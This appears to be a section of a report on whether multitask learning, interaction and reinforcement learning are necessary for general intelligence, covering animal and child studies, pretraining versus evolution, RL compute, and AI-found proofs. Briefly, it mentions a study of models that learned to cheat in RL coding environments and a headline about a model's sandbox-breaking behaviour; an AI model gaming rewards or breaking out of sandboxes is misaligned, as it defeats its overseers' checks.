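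Attention is a harder objection to answer, because a kitten that sits in a basket has little reason to look where it is going. In 1988, Richard Walk and colleagues let some kittens that couldn't walk around watch toy cars racing on a track. Those kittens learned to judge depth, while kittens with similar exposure to light but nothing to hold their attention did not. This suggests that the original passive kittens lacked a reason to look. Their deficit was also short-lived, since they performed normally after two days of moving freely in the light.

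In Held's experiments on people, those who wore prisms that shifted their view adapted if they walked around, but not if somebody pushed them in a wheelchair. They didn't adapt when they steered the wheelchair themselves either, although steering is interaction in the sense used here. So Held's own results suggest that people have to practise the particular movement, not just control what they see. But several other teams found that people could adapt during passive movement, or without moving at all.

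### Growing up with little movement

Children who can barely move from birth provide a more direct test of whether human intelligence requires physical interaction. Spinal muscular atrophy is an inherited disease that weakens the muscles but usually leaves thinking intact. Without treatment, many children with it never walk, and some never sit up. In 2002, Arpad von Gontard and colleagues tested 96 children and adolescents with the disease, which varied in severity. Their average intelligence was no lower than that of their siblings or of healthy children.

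The Irish writer Christopher Nolan had severe cerebral palsy from birth and couldn't speak or control his limbs. He typed with a pointer attached to his forehead, and he won a major British literary prize in his early twenties.

This is strong evidence that a person can become generally intelligent without handling many objects or exploring on foot. (Some studies have found delays in spatial skills among children who can't move around by themselves, which would fit the results with the kittens.) But it doesn't show that a child could learn by observation alone. Children with severe motor impairments still choose where to look, and other people respond when they cry, smile or, in many cases, ask questions. A girl who asks her father to drop a spoon is doing an experiment, even though he carries it out. It would be unethical to deprive a child of all such interaction to test whether it's necessary.

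### What a model learned from one child's video

Researchers can train a model without interaction. *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (Vong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used recordings from a camera that one child wore at intervals between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The recordings contained 61 hours of video, about 1% of the child's waking life over those months, and 37,500 transcribed utterances.

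The model consisted of one network for images and one for words. Training made their outputs more similar when an image and an utterance came from the same moment, and less similar when they didn't. The team then tested the model by giving it a word, such as "ball", and four images from the child's world. It picked the correct image 61.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. A version trained on images and utterances paired at random scored 26.7%, so the learning depended on pairing words with images from the same moment.

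CLIP, a model trained on 400 million captioned images from the web, scored only a little higher, at 66.7%. The difference was much larger for unfamiliar pictures of single objects on a white background, where CLIP scored 99.4% and the child-trained model scored 34.7%.

So a learner with no body, no goals and no reward can work out what some words refer to. But Vong and colleagues acknowledge that the child's own actions shaped the training data. The camera pointed wherever the child's head did, and adults tended to talk about whatever the child was doing. The model therefore relied on the child's interaction, even though it never interacted itself. Matching nouns to pictures is also only a small part of learning a language.

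One of the model's mistakes shows how acting could help a learner. Adults mostly said "hand" while the child was playing with sand, so the model confused the two. A child can separate them by holding up a clean hand and waiting to hear what a parent calls it. Purely observational data don't include this kind of intervention.

### How much do people imitate?

In Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* (2025), Sutton denies that imitation, the method closest to pretraining, is a basic way of learning. He says psychologists have found basic animal processes for prediction and for trial and error, but none for imitation. Infants wave their hands and move their eyes without anyone showing them how. Squirrels learn about the world without school, and he considers school a late exception even in humans.

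His best point is that a baby who hears "ball" gets no information about what to do with its tongue and has to find that out by trying. When a language model learns from text, by contrast, each training example contains the action it should take, the next token.

Young songbirds have the same problem. A zebra finch memorises an adult's song and then practises for weeks until its own song matches. In 2016, Vikram Gadagkar and colleagues found that a finch's dopamine neurons respond to whether a note came out better or worse than expected, much as a monkey's respond to getting more or less juice than expected. So the finch gets its goal by imitation and finds the movements by something like RL. This supports Sutton's view that copying isn't enough, but the finch still learns an important skill from another bird's example.

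The evidence on very young infants mostly supports Sutton's view. In 1977, Andrew Meltzoff and Keith Moore reported that newborns stick out their tongues when an adult does, and the finding was famous for decades. In 2016, Janine Oostenbroek and colleagues tested 106 infants four times in their first nine weeks, with a wider range of gestures, and found no sign of imitation.

The evidence from children aged about one and older is much less favourable to him. In 1988, Meltzoff let 14-month-olds watch an adult switch on a light box by touching it with the forehead. A week later, two thirds of them did the same, while none of the infants who hadn't seen it did. Later work found that infants copied the odd method far less often if the adult's hands had been wrapped in a blanket, presumably because they saw that the adult had an obvious reason to use the forehead, which takes more than reproducing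 an action.

Children also copy steps that serve no purpose, which psychologists call over-imitation. In 2005, Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten showed chimpanzees and young children how to get a reward out of a puzzle box, and included some useless steps. When the box was transparent, which made the useless steps obvious, the chimpanzees skipped them but the children kept copying them.

The children's habit is valuable when nobody can see which steps matter, even though the chimpanzees look cleverer here. Bitter cassava, a root that feeds many people in the tropics, contains compounds that release cyanide. Some Amazonian peoples scrape, grate, wash and boil it and leave it to stand for days. A cook who experimented would find that boiling alone removes most of the bitterness and prevents immediate illness. She would drop the other steps, save hours of work every day and poison her family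 over several years. Her own experience would reinforce this mistake, which she would avoid by copying her mother exactly.

Patel gave Sutton a similar example from the anthropologist Joseph Henrich. Nobody can work out alone how to hunt a seal in the Arctic and prepare the meat safely, so each generation has to copy its elders and perhaps make small improvements. Sutton agreed but called it "a small thing on top of basic trial-and-error learning". He thinks that if we understood a squirrel, we would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence.

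The part of human intelligence that Sutton considers small may be most of what an AGI developer wants, because an AGI has to do the intellectual work of a capable human, and no squirrel does any of it. In 2007, Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to more than 100 chimpanzees and more than 100 two-year-olds. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on problems with objects, space and quantities, but far better on social tasks, especially learning a solution by watching someone.

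That doesn't make imitation sufficient. Somebody had to discover how to hunt the seal, and pure copyists would never have improved the method.

### Evolution and pretraining

Human childhood provides little evidence about whether multitask learning is necessary, because nobody grows up with only one task. But adults who practise a single task intensively can develop a very narrow skill. Around 1980, a student known as S.F. practised recalling spoken digits for more than 200 hours. The number he could recall rose from 7 to 79, but he could still remember only about six letters.

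The larger set of tasks may have come before birth. Karpathy's example is a zebra that runs after its mother within minutes of being born, much like the newborn gazelle in "Reward is enough". Evolution selected genomes over many generations and in many environments, according to whether the animals carrying them reproduced. We can't repeat that process, so he proposes pretraining on internet text as a practical substitute, which he calls "crappy evolution". Both give a learner enough of a start for later trial and error to succeed. In an essay that MarketNews reposted, Karpathy grants that supervised learning is nearly absent among animals but doesn't think engineers should avoid it for that reason.

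Patel objected that evolution supplies a way of learning more than it supplies knowledge, because a genome is too small to describe a brain. The arithmetic supports him, since the human genome has about three billion letters at two bits each, or 750 megabytes, and the brain has something like 100 trillion connections. The genome therefore has one bit for roughly every 16,000 connections. Even at one byte each, the weights of DeepSeek-R1-Zero take up nearly 900 times as much space as the genome, and pretraining can store facts in them directly.

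This limit may have been useful, because a genome that couldn't store the right response to every environment had to encode something more general. Similarly, small transformers kept a general method when there were too many training tasks to memorise. Karpathy largely accepted Patel's objection. He replied that pretraining both fills the model with knowledge and builds circuits for learning in context. Building those circuits is the part that resembles evolution, and he suspects that the knowledge sometimes gets in the way. He would like to remove much of it and keep what he calls a cognitive core.

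The analogy between evolution and pretraining also fails in a way that matters more for RL. Pretraining copies the output of brains that evolution had already produced, while evolution had no existing intelligence to copy. It selected genomes by their results, which makes it closer to evolution strategies than to text prediction, although fitness may not reduce to a single reward. If selection by results counts as RL, then RL helped produce every human and, indirectly, every model trained on human text, but developers don't have to repeat that process.

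Pretraining also uses data far less efficiently than people do. Someone who hears seven million words a year, a high estimate, has heard 140 million by the age of 20. DeepSeek's base model trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which is roughly 80,000 times as many words. Humans evidently have something that lets them learn much more from the same number of words. It could be abilities that evolved, the senses, or the freedom to act and choose what to learn from next. Every child has some of each, so we can't tell from ordinary development how much each contributes.

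## Do the most capable AI systems show that all three are needed?

Every leading AI system of late 2026 appears to combine multitask learning, interaction and reinforcement learning (RL). Developers pretrain a large network on varied data and then train it by RL in many environments, and the finished model acts on files, websites and programs. These systems are the best evidence that the combination works, but no developer has published a comparison at this scale that leaves out one of the three.

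### What the developers disclose

OpenAI is the most direct about its methods. *GPT-6 Astra*, its announcement of the model released in September 2026, credits "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment". OpenAI also reports that it improved the model's alignment partly by changing how it grades answers during RL. Its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that the model isn't a fine-tuned version of an older one and that the data disclosures also apply to later releases in the same line. GPT-6.2 Astra is presumably one of those releases, so it was probably trained on the same kinds of data. OpenAI doesn't list its RL environments.

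Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 lists web pages, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models as training data. After pretraining, the models went through "rigorous post-training and fine-tuning", a description that doesn't mention RL. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, found no meaningful change in this part of the card for the current version. It is still safe to infer that Fable 5.2 was trained with RL, because in 2025 Anthropic researchers published a study of models that learned to cheat in coding environments taken from the company's own RL training.

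Google (2026) lists web documents, code, images, audio and video as pretraining data for Gemini, and instructions, RL data and human preferences as data for the later stages. That July summary predates Gemini 4, but the older *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* describes the same stages, so Gemini 4 probably went through all of them too.

Open weights don't reveal how a developer trained a model. In July, Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights (Isshiki, 2026). The best clue to its training is Moonshot's 2025 report on an earlier model, Kimi K2, which was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens of text and later by RL in real and simulated environments.

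NVIDIA gives a fuller account of a much smaller model, Nemotron 3.5 Lightning. After supervised fine-tuning on synthetic examples, the company applied GRPO, a reinforcement learning (RL) algorithm, to mathematics, code, science, instruction following, tool use, long conversations and structured output. The RL stage was therefore also multitask learning, and the tool-use environments made it interactive. Removing it would remove some of all three ingredients at once.

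Broad training seems to help models with tasks they weren't trained on. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes Anthropic's claims that Fable 5.2 can control robots on tasks it was never explicitly trained for, and that it beat most specialised systems on RoboDojo, a test with a simulated two-armed robot. These claims favour broad training over training for one job, but Anthropic hasn't said how much related material the model had seen.

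### How much computation goes into reinforcement learning

The three leading companies don't publish how they divide computation between pretraining and RL. Fast Company Middle East's *OpenAI unleashes Astra, its most capable and controversial model yet* reports that OpenAI used more than 100,000 GPUs to train Astra, but gives no breakdown. A few other developers have disclosed more about this split. DeepSeek published the GPU hours for R1-Zero and its base model, and later gave a lower limit for DeepSeek-V3.2. xAI showed a chart when it launched Grok 4. Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026) reports that Cursor disclosed a comparison for its coding model Composer 1.5.

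| Model | Released | Computation after pretraining, relative to pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | January 2025 | about 4% |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | roughly equal |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | more than 10% |
| Composer 1.5 | early 2026 | more than 100% |

The figures aren't strictly comparable because those for DeepSeek-V3.2 and Composer 1.5 cover all post-training, though RL was most of it. Digital Applied concludes that post-training now takes more computation than pretraining at the leading laboratories. Evidence from one coding model can't establish that, and the share of computation used for RL could differ a lot between companies.

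A stage's share of the computation doesn't measure its importance either. R1-Zero's fivefold gain on AIME came from the smallest share in the table. The argument depends more on how much performance can rise with further RL.

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) measured this in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, with experiments that took more than 400,000 GPU hours. They found that a model's success rate on unseen problems follows an S-shaped curve:

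$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{B}}$$

Here $C$ is the computation used for RL, $R_0$ is the success rate at the start and $A$ is the ceiling. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the computation needed for half of the possible gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises. Suppose a model starts at 20%, with a ceiling of 60%, a $B$ of 1 and a $C_{\text{mid}}$ of 10,000 GPU hours. It reaches 40% after 10,000 hours and 56% after 90,000. Another 900,000 hours would add less than four percentage points.

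The team fitted the curve to the early part of a run and predicted the rest quite accurately, up to 100,000 GPU hours. Most changes to the algorithm affected only how quickly the model approached its ceiling, but some raised the ceiling, as did a larger base model. The larger model overtook one with 8 billion weights after about a sixth as much RL computation. On this evidence, better pretraining makes RL more productive, so the two aren't simple substitutes. The ceiling is specific to a model, method and set of problems, and changing any of them may raise it.

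Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argued in two essays in 2025 that RL is a very inefficient way to improve a model. He noted that on a long task, a model may write a million tokens and receive at most one bit of feedback. Ord estimated that RL gives a model between a thousand and a million times less information per unit of computation than pretraining does.

He also estimated from OpenAI's charts for its early reasoning models that raising the AIME score from about 20% to 80% took roughly 100 times as much computation to answer questions, or roughly 10,000 times as much in RL training. Developers could manage such increases while RL used a tiny share of training computation. If RL uses 4% as much computation as pretraining, a tenfold increase in RL raises the total by about a third. Once RL uses as much as pretraining, the next tenfold increase makes the total 5.5 times as large.

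Ord suspected that progress from RL would therefore slow down, but overall progress hasn't slowed. Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's finding that a change of slope now describes the trend in its models' general capabilities better than a one-time jump does. This doesn't refute Ord's estimates, because they hold the method fixed, while developers have also improved their algorithms, environments and pretraining. Nobody outside the companies can tell how much each improvement contributed.

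### Can systems built on human data make discoveries?

Silver's objection to language models, in its strongest form, implies that systems built on human data can't discover anything people don't already know. Mathematics is a good test of this because computers can check proofs and specialists can tell whether the results are new.

In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-written proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, an open problem since 2002. The conjecture concerns puzzles in which every rule links two unknowns, so that the value of either determines the value of the other. If some choice of values satisfies every rule, it is easy to find. The conjecture is that a puzzle whose best choice breaks just a few rules can be extremely hard to tell from one in which every choice breaks nearly all of them. The proof has a version for the proof checker Lean. In his essay *The Mathocalypse*, the complexity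 theorist Scott Aaronson reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction.

In November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, another old problem in complexity theory. For a two-by-two table of numbers with *a* and *b* above *c* and *d*, the determinant is *ad* − *bc*, and the permanent is almost the same, *ad* + *bc*. There is a fast method for the determinant of a large table, but the new proofs show that no method using only additions and multiplications can compute the permanent in a number of steps that grows like a fixed power of the table's size.

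These results refute the strong prediction, because the companies' models start from human text and have proved theorems that no person had proved. But the models were almost certainly trained with RL too, and mathematics suits RL unusually well, so a defender of Silver's position can reply that the discoveries came from experience. The proofs also depend on what the models had read, because nobody could pose or solve these problems without the definitions and partial results that people worked out over decades.

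So the proofs are evidence for the combination. They don't show what pretraining alone could have achieved with a long search and a proof checker, and no system trained without human data has produced anything comparable. The companies have said too little about how they trained and ran the models behind these proofs for outsiders to tell how much each part contributed.

People may also have contributed directly. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with Claude on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reported the proof before others had checked it. A mathematician who chooses the problem and recognises a promising idea is part of the system that made the discovery. Anthropic describes one of Fable 5.2's results in physics as largely the model's own work. In 2003, physicists gave up on calculating whether black holes form abruptly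 or gradually in very small model universes, because the calculation was too laborious. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Fable 5.2 finished it and found that they form abruptly. The result is new, though people had already worked out what to calculate.

An older experiment comes closer to testing discovery without RL. In 2023, Bernardino Romera-Paredes and colleagues at Google DeepMind published FunSearch, in which a language model writes short programs, a checker scores them, and the best ones go back into the model's input as examples for the next attempt. The researchers didn't change the model's weights during the search. In one test, they used FunSearch on a generalised version of the card game Set, looking for the most cards a player can lay out without any three forming a match. For cards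 with eight attributes instead of the usual four, the largest known layout had 496 cards, and FunSearch found one with 512.

FunSearch made a real discovery with a model trained on text and code, a checker and a great many attempts. The search was RL under Silver and Sutton's wide definition but not under the narrow one, because the scores only determined what went into the model's next prompt. FunSearch therefore shows that a model can discover something without RL in the narrow sense. Its result was far more modest than a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, though, so RL may well be necessary in practice for harder discoveries.

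Current models look much less inventive where nothing can check their ideas quickly. In Anthropic's biology tests of Mythos 5.1, experts and generalists found that the model rarely produced new ideas and kept returning to the same design, however they phrased the request. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Anthropic says that Mythos 5.2 still overrates the novelty of small variations. We'd expect this contrast if RL with automatic checks were responsible for the discoveries in mathematics. But we'd also expect it if biology were harder because the facts have to come from experiments, or if a checker mattered mainly during the search and not during training.

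Some researchers have a narrower doubt, about whether AI can form new concepts rather than produce new results. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) discusses possible obstacles to superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms large groups of human experts. One, proposed by co-author Alexander Lerchner, is that a model trained only on science from before Newton would probably never reach general relativity, because it would have to invent calculus, gravitation and electromagnetism rather than combine existing ideas. Isshiki's guide quotes Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, as saying that today's AI clearly couldn't derive general relativity from what Einstein knew in the early 1900s.

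The Unique Games proof weakens this doubt but doesn't remove it. The model's construction was new, not just a rearrangement of old steps, but the model built it within a theory that people had already developed. If inventing concepts does require testing them against the physical world, as Lerchner's argument suggests, progress in inventing them would depend on the speed of experiments. That would be a case for interaction, but RL would be only one way to learn from the results.

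### From "everyone uses it" to "it is necessary"

Differences between successful systems can show that something isn't necessary. Google trains Gemini on chips it designed, for example, so a leading model doesn't require Nvidia's. But leading models all use broad pretraining and RL, so comparing them can't show that either is unnecessary. They also share other features, such as splitting text into tokens, that few people would call requirements for general intelligence.

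Part of the uniformity comes from habit and imitation. Researchers move between the same few companies, read the same papers and use similar software. The companies also train on output from other models, as Anthropic acknowledges, so a developer that skipped RL would still benefit indirectly from the RL used to train those models.

Competition also encourages companies to use the same methods. Each will adopt a method that gives it an advantage, and none has much reason to spend heavily on a model it expects to be worse just to find out whether a training stage was essential.

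Doing without an ingredient also becomes more practical as computing power grows. Genewein and colleagues estimate, conservatively, that the effective computing power available for AI grows about tenfold a year. They multiply 1.5 for better hardware, 2.5 for more investment and 3 for more efficient algorithms. At that rate, if some alternative to RL needs 1,000 times as much computation today, developers could have enough computing power for it in about three years. They might still prefer RL, which would have become easier to run too, but it would no longer be necessary in practice.

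A good experiment would start with one base model of current size, trained only on text from before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, because the web now contains a lot of output from models trained by RL. The researchers would make several copies and give each the same amount of extra computation. They would use it to train one copy by RL in many environments. For the other copies, they would use it for training on solutions written by people, for more pretraining, or for search with a fixed model. They would then test every copy on long, unfamiliar tasks, where an advantage in reliability matters most.

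To test how the three ingredients work together, the researchers would need eight versions of the system, one for each combination. If one run cost $1 billion, all eight would cost $8 billion. The researchers would also have to separate interaction from reward, for example by having a teacher correct the model's moves.

Smaller models make this affordable, and curves like those Khatri and colleagues fitted could help extrapolate the results to larger ones. But effects can reverse with size. Google's instruction tuning, for example, helped a large model and harmed small ones. An effect found in a model with 8 billion weights might be reversed in one a hundred times larger.

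The nearest published comparison comes from the Allen Institute for AI, which released its Olmo 3 models in November 2025 with a saved copy from each stage of training. These are the approximate scores of its reasoning model with 32 billion weights:

| Stage completed | Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | Following unusual instructions (IFBench) |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 66% | 37% |
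| Training on preferred and rejected answers | 71% | 34% |
| RL | 73% | 48% |

Olmo had most of its mathematical ability before RL. RL made a larger difference to instruction following, and three more weeks of it added about five points on AIME and more than 20 on IFBench. RL's contribution might have seemed minor from the first version alone. The comparison also removes only Olmo's own RL, not the RL used to train the models that wrote much of its fine-tuning data. The institute compared stages in a fixed order and didn't spend the computation used for RL on another method instead, so the scores don't show what the same amount of computation would have achieved without RL.

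### What researchers expect from the present recipe

Some people at the leading companies think the recipe has already produced AGI. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to "the AGI era" when the company released Astra. According to Fast Company Middle East, OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that do most economically valuable work better than people. This standard differs from doing most intellectual tasks about as well as a capable person, and it gives the company more room to choose what counts. Mowshowitz reports that Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton School, calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI or "jagged AGI" because its abilities are so uneven.

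Others expect the same approach to go much further but don't claim that it has already reached AGI. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup* puts many researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, and some at Google DeepMind, in this group. Hassabis is more cautious and has said that AGI may take one or two more breakthroughs.

Tim Genewein, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, published *What comes after AGI?* in November 2026 for the company's DeepMind Institute. The essay describes four routes from AGI to superintelligence: larger models and more data, new technical paradigms, better coordination between many agents, and AI that improves AI. Several of these could advance at once. Scaling has worked so far, but good data are running short and larger models bring diminishing returns. The discussion of new paradigms is the most relevant to current AI methods.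 According to *Что будет после AGI* (2026), a Russian summary of the essay, Genewein lists weaknesses in continual learning, world models, decision-making and the creation of new concepts. He reports no consensus on whether developers can fix these by improving existing designs.

Genewein's routes begin after AGI, so they don't settle whether the recipe can reach it. In the longer report, he and his colleagues say with low confidence that the two most likely outcomes are that progress stalls before AGI or that it continues fairly smoothly from AGI to a weak form of superintelligence.

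The sceptics agree that something is missing but disagree about what. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that language models represent about a quarter of intelligence. Jerry Tworek, who helped develop OpenAI's reasoning models, left to found Core Automation and regards continual learning as one of the last missing pieces. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence to look for approaches beyond current language models.

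Few critics of this approach want to remove interaction or reward, though LeCun would keep RL to a minimum. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether the three components are enough in their present form, and much less about whether a developer could drop one. Many of the people quoted on either side run or work for companies whose investments depend on the answer.
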